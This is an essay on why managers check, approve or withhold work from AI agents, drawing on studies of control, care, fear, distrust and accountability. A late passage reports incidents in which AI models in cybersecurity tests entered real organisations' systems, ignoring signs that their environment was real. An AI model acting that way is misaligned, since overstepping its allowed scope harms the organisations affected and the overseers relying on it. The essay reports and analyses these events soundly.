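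Managers may also do a task themselves to show care, which is a separate reason from keeping control or getting a better result. When an employee's father has died, a message from her manager matters to her partly because the manager took the time to write it. An AI assistant could write a better message, but she might still feel that the manager was too busy to write to her personally.

In Study 1, 206 managers imagined that their company offered an AI assistant to collect feedback from their direct reports. On average, they were willing to use it 44% of the time and would otherwise ask for the feedback themselves. Raveendhran and colleagues treat this as reluctance because it is significantly below 50%. But the reluctance is mild, and only 16.5% of the managers said they wouldn't use the assistant in any situation. Asked when and why they wouldn't use it, 52.9% gave answers about showing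 care and 28.2% gave answers about control. The people who sorted these answers looked only for those two motives, so the figures don't show how many managers doubted that the assistant would do the job well.

Study 2 tested the two motives in an experiment. Nearly all of its 1,199 participants were employed, but they weren't necessarily managers. They imagined running a marketing team of 20. Some read that managers could fully control and customise the AI, and others read that they couldn't. Everyone also read an email that ChatGPT had written to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Half read a warm version, and the other half read an efficient, distant one.

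With the warm email, participants were willing to use the AI for 31.7% of their communication, compared with 21.6% with the distant one. Full control raised the figure from 24.3% to 28.9%. The effect of care was about twice as large as the effect of control, and neither depended on the other. If the two effects add together, people offered both a caring AI and full control would still have been willing to use it for only about 34% of their communication, so most of their reluctance must have had other causes.

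Even these effects may reflect more than care and control. A cold reply to someone who is struggling is also a bad reply, so participants may have been judging the quality of the AI's writing. And an AI that managers can't adjust may be worse at the job as well as harder to control. Raveendhran and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were rather obvious, and that participants may have guessed the answer the researchers expected.

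Study 3 did more to rule out doubts about quality. In it, 302 managers considered routine messages to their own teams, such as schedule updates and project timelines. Half could hand the messages to a human executive assistant and half to an AI assistant, and both groups were told there was no risk of errors. The managers were willing to use the human assistant 48.8% of the time and the AI 41.3%. They thought using the AI would show less care, and in a statistical analysis this helped explain the difference. They did not feel significantly less in control with the AI.

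Raveendhran and colleagues conclude that the reluctance is specific to AI. That is true of the gap of 7.5 percentage points. But managers offered a human assistant would also have handled about half of the communication themselves, so most of the reluctance in this study had nothing to do with AI. The result for control makes sense in that light. A manager loses some control when she hands her messages to anybody, and a comparison of two assistants can't detect a loss that comes with both. (The questions about control were also new, whereas those about care came from an established scale.)

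The last study was the only one in which participants thought their choice was real. The researchers told 599 managers that each would lead an online team and have to ask its members for feedback on six topics. For each topic, the managers chose whether to make the calls themselves or let an AI assistant do it. They gave the assistant 71% of the operational topics, such as deadlines and the division of work, but only 31% of the sensitive ones, such as bullying. After choosing, they learned that no team existed.

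In the pretest, another group of managers rated how much each motive would matter to them, from 1 to 7. Showing care scored 1.3 points higher for sensitive topics than for operational ones, while control scored only 0.4 points higher. The wish to show care is therefore more likely to explain the gap between 71% and 31%. But a complaint about bullying can also end up in court, so a manager may not want to leave the first conversation about it to software.

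These results don't transfer easily to an agent that pays invoices. All four studies were about communicating with staff, and a payment rarely has to show that anyone cares. In the first three, people only said what they would do. The studies also offered a choice between talking to employees directly and letting the assistant do it, with no option to approve its messages before they were sent. Many managers might have been happy just to approve the messages, in which case the studies overstate how much of the work they want to keep.

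### How much of the reluctance control explains

None of these experiments measured what managers give up to keep approving an AI agent's work, so any estimate is rough. Suppose a finance manager has a control premium of 15%, at the top of the range Owens and colleagues found, meaning she would give up as much as 15% of the better option's value to stay in control. Processing the invoices her own way is worth $1,000 a month to the firm after costs. If letting the agent do it is worth $1,150, she keeps doing it herself, because that loses only 13%. If the agent's way is worth $1,300, doing it herself would lose 23%, so she hands the work to the agent. A premium of this size can decide close cases, but it can't explain why a manager would turn down a tool that is much better than her current method. The premium also might not carry over from $20 bets to her firm's money.

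The principals in the card game gave up more. Those who kept the right to decide when they should have delegated it earned 23% to 31% less than those who delegated. Which comparison fits an AI agent depends on its task. Matching invoices to orders is like relying on a quiz partner, because the manager and the agent want the same answer. Deciding which suppliers to pay first when cash is short is more like the card game, because the manager may have her own ideas about who should wait, and the agent may in effect overrule her. The wish for control probably matters more in such work, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

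The way people use agents also suggests that most of them don't value approval for its own sake. Experienced users of Claude Code have often switched to automatic approval, although they are mostly developers and they do interrupt the agent more. Most of TeamViewer's respondents also accepted systems that act, as long as they could step in. Both results resemble what Dietvorst and colleagues found, that even a little control makes people much more willing to use an algorithm.

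So the wish to stay in control probably explains a fairly small part of managers' reluctance overall, but a large part for a minority. To identify them, a company could ask each manager to estimate the agent's error rate with and without her approval. If she expects no difference and still wants to approve every small payment, a more accurate agent won't change her mind, but letting her set the matching rules might.

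## Fear of AI and distrust of AI

A manager can want to keep decisions for herself without fearing or distrusting the agent. Fear and distrust are also separate motives, though people often call both "distrust". Fear is a response to a perceived threat, while distrust is an expectation that a person or system will fail or do harm. An auditor can calmly distrust a company while checking its books, and a clerk can fear a machine that she expects to work perfectly. A more accurate invoice agent would reassure a manager who distrusts it, but it might alarm one who fears for her job.

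### Distrust as more than low trust

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, argued that people can trust and distrust the same person at the same time. They define distrust as a confident negative expectation about how someone will behave, whereas most dictionaries define it as a lack of trust. A manager who installed an invoice agent yesterday has no confident expectations of it, good or bad, so she has little trust in it but doesn't distrust it. If it then changes a supplier's bank details without asking, and she expects it to do so again, she distrusts it.

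*Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) describes three ways researchers have related trust to distrust. Some put them at opposite ends of one line, so that any loss of trust is a gain in distrust. Others keep the single line but leave a neutral stretch in the middle, where the manager with the new agent would be. The 1998 theory uses two lines, one for trust, which concerns things a person hopes for, and one for distrust, which concerns things she fears. A manager can therefore be high on both. For example, she may be confident that the agent will match invoices correctly and just as confident that it will obey a forged email asking for an urgent payment.

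If trust and distrust lie on one line, 500 correct payments should gradually remove the manager's distrust. If they lie on two separate lines, the correct payments increase her trust in the matching but give her no evidence about forged emails, so her distrust remains. Guo and colleagues also cite a theory by Sitkin and Roth, who tie trust to reliability at a particular task and distrust to a general mismatch of values. On that theory, a misread digit would make the manager doubt how well the agent reads digits, but a false log entry to hide the mistake would make her doubt everything it does.

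Not everyone accepts the distinction. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, objected in 2007 that if the two are opposites, there is little to gain from treating them separately. Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal trust and distrust at work*, still describe the question as a controversy. (Lewicki is an author of both the 1998 theory and the 2017 review.)

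In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, 923 people rated eight statements about AI, and the researchers looked for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Six statements, including "AI makes fair decisions" and "AI is trustworthy", formed one group. The other two, "AI can intentionally do bad things" and "AI can intentionally give wrong advice", formed a second. People's answers to the first group were a poor guide to their answers to the second. This is limited evidence that distrust and fear of AI are separate attitudes, because the two statements in the second group are so alike that they would probably go together anyway, and the researchers used a statistical method that keeps the groups independent of each other.

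Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, built a questionnaire on the same idea and tested it on 385 people in the UK. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers very well, but this is less surprising than it looks because a language model had written the candidate questions to match the two-part theory. The distrust questions also cover feelings such as anxiety and worry. A study that used this questionnaire would therefore find that frightened people distrust AI partly because the distrust score already includes their fear.

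Neither study involved managers. But whether distrust is a separate scale from trust or the low end of the same scale, a manager can clearly think an AI agent is mediocre without expecting it to cause harm.

### What a manager may be afraid of

Researchers usually call fear of AI "AI anxiety". *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* traces it to threats to a person's competence, job security and sense of control. A questionnaire called the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale has 21 statements in four groups. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example from each group: that learning to use AI makes the person anxious, that AI will replace someone's job, that it may make people dependent, and that humanoid AI is scary.

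Researchers often add the scores for the four groups into one total. A finance manager who expects to lose her job and a student who dislikes humanoid robots could have the same total, so a correlation between the total and trust would do little to explain why the manager reads the payments. None of the four groups specifically covers being blamed for an AI's mistake, which may well be her most practical fear.

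A manager could have at least three fears about AI. She may fear losing her job, or the standing that came with running a team of eight. She may fear being blamed if a payment goes wrong. Or she may fear AI's effects on society, such as putting millions of people out of work. Checking the batch of payments can protect her from blame but can't prevent mass unemployment. It may help her keep her job, if only because the finance director sees her doing something the AI agent doesn't.

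Suppose the agent has paid 12,000 invoices in a year with six small errors, and the director has begun to ask what the team is for. The manager fears the agent because it works well, not because she distrusts it. If she spends her mornings checking payments and reports every trivial mistake, a colleague may think she doubts the quality of its work, and she may come to believe this herself.

Another manager has a cheap matching tool that confuses suppliers with similar names. She expects it to fail, so she checks everything, but she isn't afraid of it because her job looks safe. A third manager has the same tool and a chief executive who has read that it can replace her department. She distrusts the tool and also fears it, because she can lose her job to a bad system if the people above her believe it works.

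If an update halves the agent's error rate, the second manager should relax, but the first will worry more than before. Demonstrating the agent's accuracy, the usual remedy for "distrust", would therefore add to her worry.

*“Remaining Vigilant” While “Enjoying Prosperity”* hypothesizes that using AI makes employees more anxious about being replaced, because businesses have seen how accurate and efficient it is. *From Synergy to Strain*, by contrast, argues that employees who trust AI are more likely to see it as a partner, and so feel less insecure working with it. Both may be right about different people. For example, an accountant whose skill is judging disputes has more reason to welcome an agent that does the matching than one whose skill is matching.

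### Surveys that measure both

For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 1,040 people in the UK and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI and their agreement with "AI scares me" from 1 to 7. People who were more frightened of AI trusted it less. With other attitudes held constant, including optimism about AI and trust in government and scientists, the most frightened people in the UK scored about 1.1 points lower on trust than the least frightened. In Japan the difference was about 0.6 points.

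The result for jobs was different. Respondents in work also rated the statement that AI would replace their job role entirely. In the UK, their answers had no clear link with trust. In Japan, people who expected to lose their jobs to AI trusted it slightly more, by about 0.4 points from one end of the scale to the other. Pickering and colleagues suggest that a country with an ageing population and too few workers may see automation as necessary. A simpler possibility is that people who think AI is very capable have a reason both to trust it and to expect it to do their jobs. The statement also measures what people expect rather than how they feel about it, so a worker two years from retirement might agree with it and not mind.

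For the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 61% were at least moderately worried about AI and 68% at least moderately optimistic, so at least 29% were both. Worry was only weakly linked to trust. In a statistical model of the answers, concern about the risks of AI had a weight of −0.08, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.62 for confidence in laws and in the organisations that use AI.

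The link between fear and trust is stronger in Pickering's survey than in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, probably in part because the questions differ. Gillespie and colleagues asked how concerned people were about a list of risks, such as cyberattacks and misinformation. A person can take cyberattacks very seriously without finding AI scary.

Gillespie and colleagues call these factors "drivers" of trust, but the weights are correlations from a single survey. Fear may reduce trust, but trust may also reduce fear, or a bad experience may have caused both the fear and the low trust. Pickering and colleagues say that their own results show associations, not causes.

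Changes over time also suggest that fear doesn't keep people from using AI. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, the share of people who felt worried rose from 49% in 2022 to 62% in 2024, and the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Yet the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. One kind of fear may encourage use, since 48% of employees were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use AI. Employees under more strain also tended to report more careless use, such as relying on output they hadn't evaluated (a correlation of 0.31).

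Employees in the survey also reported how often they verified AI output, considered the tool's limitations and took similar precautions. Those who trusted AI more did less of this (a weight of −0.24), which supports the common view that people check what they don't trust. Bad effects of AI at work, such as more stress or privacy risks, were linked to slightly more checking (0.06). Knowing about AI had the strongest link to checking (0.41), so a manager who checks a lot may simply understand the technology better than her colleagues.

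Worry about AI is widespread, but many employees still don't always check its output. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), Lockey and Gillespie report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though 24% did so only rarely.

Distrust is also an uncommon reason for avoiding AI. About 27% of employees never deliberately used it at work. Of these, 58% said it wasn't helpful or needed, and only 12% (about 3% of all employees) said they didn't trust it. But these people were deciding whether to use a tool such as ChatGPT, and a manager has more to fear from an agent that can pay bills.

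Managers tend to trust AI more than their staff do, and they also seem less afraid of job losses. In the Melbourne survey, they were more likely than staff to expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. Fear of replacement is therefore unlikely to explain why most managers check AI's work, though a manager whose own team is shrinking may still be afraid.

To find out whether fear itself makes people check an agent's work, a researcher would have to vary the fear while keeping the agent the same. For example, she could tell half of a group of managers that their company plans to cut finance jobs, give everyone the same batch of payments and the same record of past errors, and count how many payments each manager opened. If the managers who were told about the cuts opened more, the agent's quality couldn't be the reason. Surveys can't isolate fear in this way, but experimenters have varied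 the errors that people see and then measured trust.

### How people learn from an AI's errors

People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a reaction that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants chose between forecasts by an algorithm and by a person, and earned more if the forecasts were accurate. The algorithm was better than the human forecaster but still made mistakes, and participants who had first seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. They forgave the human's errors more readily than the algorithm's.

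The participants had no job to lose to the algorithm, so fear of replacement can't explain their choice. They seem to have expected an algorithm to be nearly perfect, or to have believed that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. The second belief is reasonable for a fixed formula, but less so for an invoice agent whose manager can rewrite its instructions after every error.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed that the kind of error matters too. They argue that people judge an AI as they would a person. If an accountant can't add two numbers, her employer has good reason to doubt that she can consolidate a group's accounts, because people who can do the hard task can almost always do the easy one. An AI that fails at an easy task may still be able to do a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5,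 an outdated model. ChatGPT solved 82% and the people 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard.

Participants in the first experiment expected problems that are hard for people to be hard for ChatGPT too. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and then gave a new estimate. They lowered their estimates more after a failure if the other problem was easy for people, and raised them more after a success if it was hard for people. In this set of problems, human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT's performance, so they were wrong to take it into account in both cases.

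The same habit can produce too much trust. In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Each person then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average, and giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". People apparently assumed that anything so good at hard problems must be good at easy ones, especially if it seemed human.

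The third experiment used a real product, a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about parenting. About 900 parents and expecting parents read conversations in which it had given useless answers. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. Even so, trust fell 75% further among those who saw the strange mistakes, and 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot at the end, compared with 49% of the rest. Most of Dewey's answers are in fact very useful. (Few people in either group went on to use it, 1.3% against 3.3%, or roughly six people against fifteen.)

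An AI agent that processes invoices might read a blurred 98 as 89, or it might match an invoice for printer paper to an order for a forklift. If each mistake costs the firm $200 and happens once in a thousand invoices, the two are equally bad, but the manager will probably forgive the first and talk about the second for months. She may start to check everything, including work the agent does well.

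Her reaction is partly rational. The forklift error is little evidence of the agent's average error rate, but it does show that she can't predict the agent's errors from what she would find easy. If she had planned to check only the difficult invoices, she should now check some easy ones too. But she would be wrong to conclude that the agent must be bad at everything. Checking a random sample of its work would be a better test of that than any single error, however strange.

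In other experiments, people have favored algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then offered them advice. People relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Kopka and colleagues cite an MIT study in which patients often trusted an AI's medical recommendations more than a doctor's, even when the AI was wrong.

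These results are compatible with Dietvorst's. Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, and patients may not recognise bad medical advice. People may well begin with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm and their own judgment, and that professionals who make forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. A finance manager is more like these professionals than like the laypeople. She knows the work, she is comparing the agent with herself, and she will recognise many of its errors.

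Seeing AI make errors can also correct an inflated opinion of it. In the Melbourne survey, 54% of respondents had experienced or observed inaccurate results from AI. Gillespie and colleagues think such experiences partly explain why employees' trust has fallen since 2022, and they call this decline a healthy correction.

### A moral panic?

Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, argues that many of managers' fears about AI are exaggerated. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026), he writes that much of the resistance to delegating work to AI "has all the marks of a moral panic", in which people judge the technology by its most alarming failures, discount its benefits, and treat its use as a moral violation rather than a management decision. He points out that earlier generations blamed novels, radio, comic books and video games for all kinds of decline, and that early traffic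 laws required a person with a red flag to walk in front of a car.

Spinellis compares AI agents with human delegates and outside suppliers. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after one trader, Nick Leeson, ran both the trading and the office that recorded it, and hid his losses. The inquiry blamed poor controls rather than delegation itself. Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 airliner that the programme finished nearly three years late. Nobody concluded from either case that managers should stop delegating. Spinellis wants managers to treat AI the same way, by asking what the task is, what controls exist and who remains accountable.

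His comparison is a good answer to a manager who refuses to delegate anything because an agent somewhere once deleted a database. But it can't show that her fear is wrong, because people can panic about a real danger. Spinellis himself says that road crashes kill about a million people a year, even though the red flags look silly now. The list of past panics also leaves out alarms that proved correct, such as the 1920s warnings about lead in petrol.

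The public doesn't appear to be panicking, either. In the Melbourne survey, 72% of people accepted the use of AI at least moderately, and fewer than half the respondents in each of the 47 countries thought the risks outweighed the benefits. People also distinguished between AI's technical ability and its safety and ethics, which someone in a panic probably wouldn't do. While 65% believed that AI systems were technically able to provide accurate output and a helpful service, only 52% believed that they were safe and ethically sound.

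Soon after Spinellis published his essay in July 2026, people had more reason to doubt that AI is safe. Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google then confirmed that some of their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

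These incidents give managers some reason to worry that an agent might carry on with its task when the situation is no longer what its instructions describe. Suppose a firm tries out its invoice agent on what everyone believes is a dummy bank account, and the account turns out to be real. A clerk who noticed live balances and the names of actual customers would probably stop and ask, but an agent might not. The incidents don't show that an invoice agent is likely to attack a supplier, because the testers had given the models hacking tasks, which no finance department does. There were also too few incidents to establish an error rate, and human error played a part, as it did at Barings.

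This expectation is closer to distrust in Lewicki's sense than to doubt about the quality of an agent's work. An agent could match every invoice correctly and still behave this way, so a long record of correct payments should do little to remove the expectation.

Spinellis concedes that an agent, unlike a conscientious employee, often won't hesitate, object or notice that an instruction makes no sense, and that it can repeat a small misunderstanding thousands of times before anyone sees it. He also thinks people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in one another, but not evidence fabricated by an AI. He therefore recommends delegating tasks that are limited, easy to observe and reversible. He would not hand over final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions, so his advice supports a finance manager who insists on approving large payments.

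But reading the payments wouldn't protect her from the kind of thing that happened in the tests, because the batch could be perfect even if the agent had logged in to a system it shouldn't have entered. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115. These practitioners seem to share this concern. They could judge what they saw, such as the agent's output and its changes to files, but were less sure what it did out of sight. They were fairly relaxed about limited, low-risk access, and stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. A manager with the same worry would do better to ask which systems the agent can enter than to reread the invoices.

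## Answering for work an AI has done

A manager who trusts an invoice agent completely, doesn't fear it and doesn't want to make its decisions may still check the payments before they go to the bank, because the finance director will ask her to explain any mistake. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of people who work with AI in healthcare, finance and management, distinguishes the authority to issue a decision from accountability, which means having to justify the decision or bear its consequences. A manager who lets an agent release payments by itself gives it authority but remains accountable for the payments.

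A manager can share accountability with a human clerk. He can explain what he did, and the firm can warn him, withhold his bonus or dismiss him. Her director may then conclude that she was right to rely on a clerk with a good record. None of this applies to an AI agent. She can rewrite its instructions or cancel the subscription, but neither makes the agent answer for a mistake. The vendor may owe the firm money under its contract, but the manager still has to explain to her director why nobody noticed the mistake.

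### What a check is worth to the person who signs

Suppose the agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, and the manager trusts this figure. The payments average $2,000, and a check costs $40 and catches 80% of errors. Each check then prevents only $1.60 in losses on average, so the firm would do better without it.

A wrong payment can also hurt the manager's own career. Suppose one that she never looked at would hurt her as much as losing $60,000. If she had looked at it and missed the error, the damage would be only $20,000, because she could show that she had followed the procedure. Checking reduces her expected loss from $60 to $4 per payment, since it catches most errors and gives her an excuse for the rest. The check is worth $56 to her, and the firm pays for the time it takes.

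Even a check that caught no errors would be worth $40 of that $56 to her, because it would replace the larger penalty with the smaller one. This may help explain why some managers approve batches faster than anyone could read them, though approval fatigue can have the same effect.

These figures are invented, but a manager in this position will check more than the firm's losses justify, like the clerk who fears losing his job over one wrong payment. Her motive to check weakens as the agent improves. At one error in ten thousand payments, the check is worth only $5.60 to her. The director could also weaken her motive, for example by telling her in writing that he accepts one error in a thousand on payments under $5,000.

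### When having to answer makes people careful

Accountability doesn't always make people check well. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached a decision, not only how it turned out.

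A finance director may meet few of these conditions. If the manager knows that the director pushed for the agent, her easiest way to please him is to find nothing wrong. If he asks only about payments that went wrong, she may look mainly for the kind of error he noticed last time. People who have to justify a decision only after committing to it also tend to look for reasons why they were right. A manager who chose the agent's price tolerance in January and has to explain it in June is in that position.

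Extra effort can even make a judgment worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account. A manager doing the same might query forty correct invoices because of their odd layout and run out of time before reaching the forged one.

The director can therefore improve the checking by asking instead which payments she opened and how she chose them, which gives her a reason to choose sensibly. He can ask this even in a month without errors, when there is nothing to blame her for.

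### Signing a payment and deciding on it

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how someone can have the right to decide and yet decide very little. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Real authority depends on information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which project is best. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only he finds out, she does best to approve what he recommends, as long as their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly could be a disaster. If *E* is the chance that she is informed and *e* the chance that he is, then the chance that he in effect makes the decision is

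(1 − *E*) × *e*.

The card game in which Fehr and colleagues' principals held on to the right to choose was based on this model.

An invoice agent has processed every invoice, so *e* is close to 1. If the manager approves all of the month's 1,000 payments but has properly read only 100, *E* is 0.1 and the agent in effect decides the other 900, though she is accountable for all 1,000. The obvious way to close this gap is to read more payments, which gives her a reason to read them even if the agent has never made a mistake.

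Aghion and Tirole also point out that a subordinate searches harder if his superior is unlikely to overrule him, which is why delegating could be worthwhile in the card game. An invoice agent's effort doesn't depend on whether it expects to be overruled, so a superior's usual reason for not overruling a subordinate doesn't apply.

### An AI on the organisation chart

If accountability makes managers check an AI's work, they should check less when someone else seems responsible. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check less when an AI system is called an employee. Their imaginary example is an invoice agent that has a name, a job title and monthly performance reviews, but needs a manager's approval to release a payment. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their company already listed AI agents on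 an organisation or workflow chart.

In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, all with built-in errors. Finance managers got budget documents and human resources managers got job descriptions. Only the stated origin of the documents varied between groups. One group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. ALEX-3 and Alex both reported to the manager. Afterwards, the managers decided whether to ask for a further review and divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system. The analysis covers the 813 managers who finished and passed an attention check.

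For the sample as a whole, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the chart. The table adds the estimated effects of each label to the averages for the AI tool:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All managers** | | | |
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
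| Asked for further review | 46% | 49% | 45% |
| Responsibility the manager took | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| **Managers with AI agents on the chart** | | | |
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for further review | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility the manager took | 51% | 42% | 57% |

The accuracy score falls when a manager misses an error or flags something that is correct. In the subgroup, the "employee" label lowered the score by about 16% and raised requests for further review by 44%. The manager's share of responsibility fell by about nine points, and the AI system's share rose by about eight.

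This result comes from a small subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, the subgroup had about 187 people, or just over 60 for each label. With groups of that size, a gap between 50% and 72% would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. That is fairly good evidence on its own, but weaker when researchers have examined several outcomes. The researchers also randomized which label managers saw but not which companies they worked at, so something other than the chart could make these managers respond differently. Wiles and colleagues looked at company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern.

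The descriptions also differed in how long the manager had known her helper, but this probably doesn't explain the results. She had "recently" started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on her team for six months, and it makes sense to check a newcomer more closely. But Alex had also been there for six months, and in the subgroup the reviews of his documents were the most accurate.

Some popular accounts leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by members of the research team, says only that managers identified 18% fewer errors. O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) gives the same figure for "people" in general. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) is more accurate, saying that the stated source generally made little difference. A later version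 of the paper, which appeared in July 2026, still gives 16%, and only for managers with AI agents on the chart, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road" by asking someone else to review the work. But at least some of the requests may have been reasonable. The experiment paid managers for requesting a further review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and they lost money if they requested one after catching most of them. A manager who knew she had reviewed a document badly was right to ask for help. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 98% of one group asked for a further review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly. A second reviewer finds errors and also shares the blame, so the experiment can't show which the managers wanted.

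The figures for all managers may be more useful than the subgroup's for understanding why managers check. On average, managers took more than half of the responsibility whether the AI tool or Alex had drafted the documents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with AI than when they work with another person. Its first study tests this by asking people to imagine assessing loan applications with either AI or another person. In Wiles's experiment, managers took slightly more responsibility for the AI tool's work than for Alex's, 59% against 56%, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

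In the subgroup, the managers who took less responsibility also reviewed less accurately, which is what we would expect if accountability makes people check. But the label may have affected responsibility and accuracy separately. Wiles's explanation is that people treat a tool's mistake as their own. She told HCAMag that if they named their spreadsheet Steve, they might start to believe that Steve had made the mistake. One manager her team interviewed had an agent called Kevin, and when something went wrong, colleagues asked why Kevin had made a mistake. An agent can't answer to the finance director for its mistakes, so Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for what it does.

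### When a member of staff has used AI

In many offices, a clerk runs the AI agent and a manager answers for the clerk. The manager then has to decide whether to believe what the clerk says about his work. Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman published six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026 on how an employee's use of AI affects a supervisor's trust in that employee. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first study in detail.

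The researchers had workers write a social media post and report how many minutes they had spent on it. Detection software then classified each post as the worker's own, a language model's or plagiarised. After learning the classification, 392 full-time managers decided whether to rely on the worker's report or pay to verify it. They never saw the post, so its quality and style couldn't influence them, and the payments didn't depend on how the worker had produced it. The probability that a manager relied on the report was 68% if the post was classified as the worker's own, 24% if it was classified as a language model's and 11% if it was classified as plagiarised.

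The managers were judging only whether the worker had told the truth about his time, but news stories can easily give a different impression. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that they decided whether to trust "an employee's report", which sounds like a document that AI had helped to write.

The drop from 68% to 24% also doesn't show how much less honest the managers thought AI users were. A manager earned $1.50 if she relied on an honest report, nothing if she relied on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 if she verified it. To earn the most on average, she should have relied on a report only if she thought the worker was more than two-thirds likely to be honest. A manager who put that chance at 70% for one worker and 60% for another would have trusted the first and checked the second. Small differences like this across many managers could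 produce a large drop.

The suspicion may also have been reasonable, because a language model can write a short post in seconds, so a worker who used one could exaggerate more. The managers' ratings of the workers' competence and professionalism didn't account for the drop.

A clerk who tells his manager that he read all 200 of the agent's invoices is also reporting his effort, and she has similar reasons to doubt him. She can easily check whether a sample of the payments is correct, but she can't easily tell whether he read the invoices or just clicked "approve". If she has to vouch for his review as well as the agent's work, she may reread the batch even if she trusts the agent more than she trusts him.

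Across the studies, the drop in trust persisted even when supervisors used AI themselves, and regardless of how important the task was. It stopped being statistically significant only when the organisation had an explicit policy encouraging AI. Tangermann overlooks this result in writing that the drop occurs even in workplaces that encourage AI, although an effect that is no longer significant may still exist. Under such a policy, a clerk's use of the agent probably no longer suggests that he was avoiding work, because the firm told him to use it.

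### What the law requires

Managers may also check an AI's work because they believe the law requires it, and for some uses of AI the law does require human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that screen job applicants, evaluate employees or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

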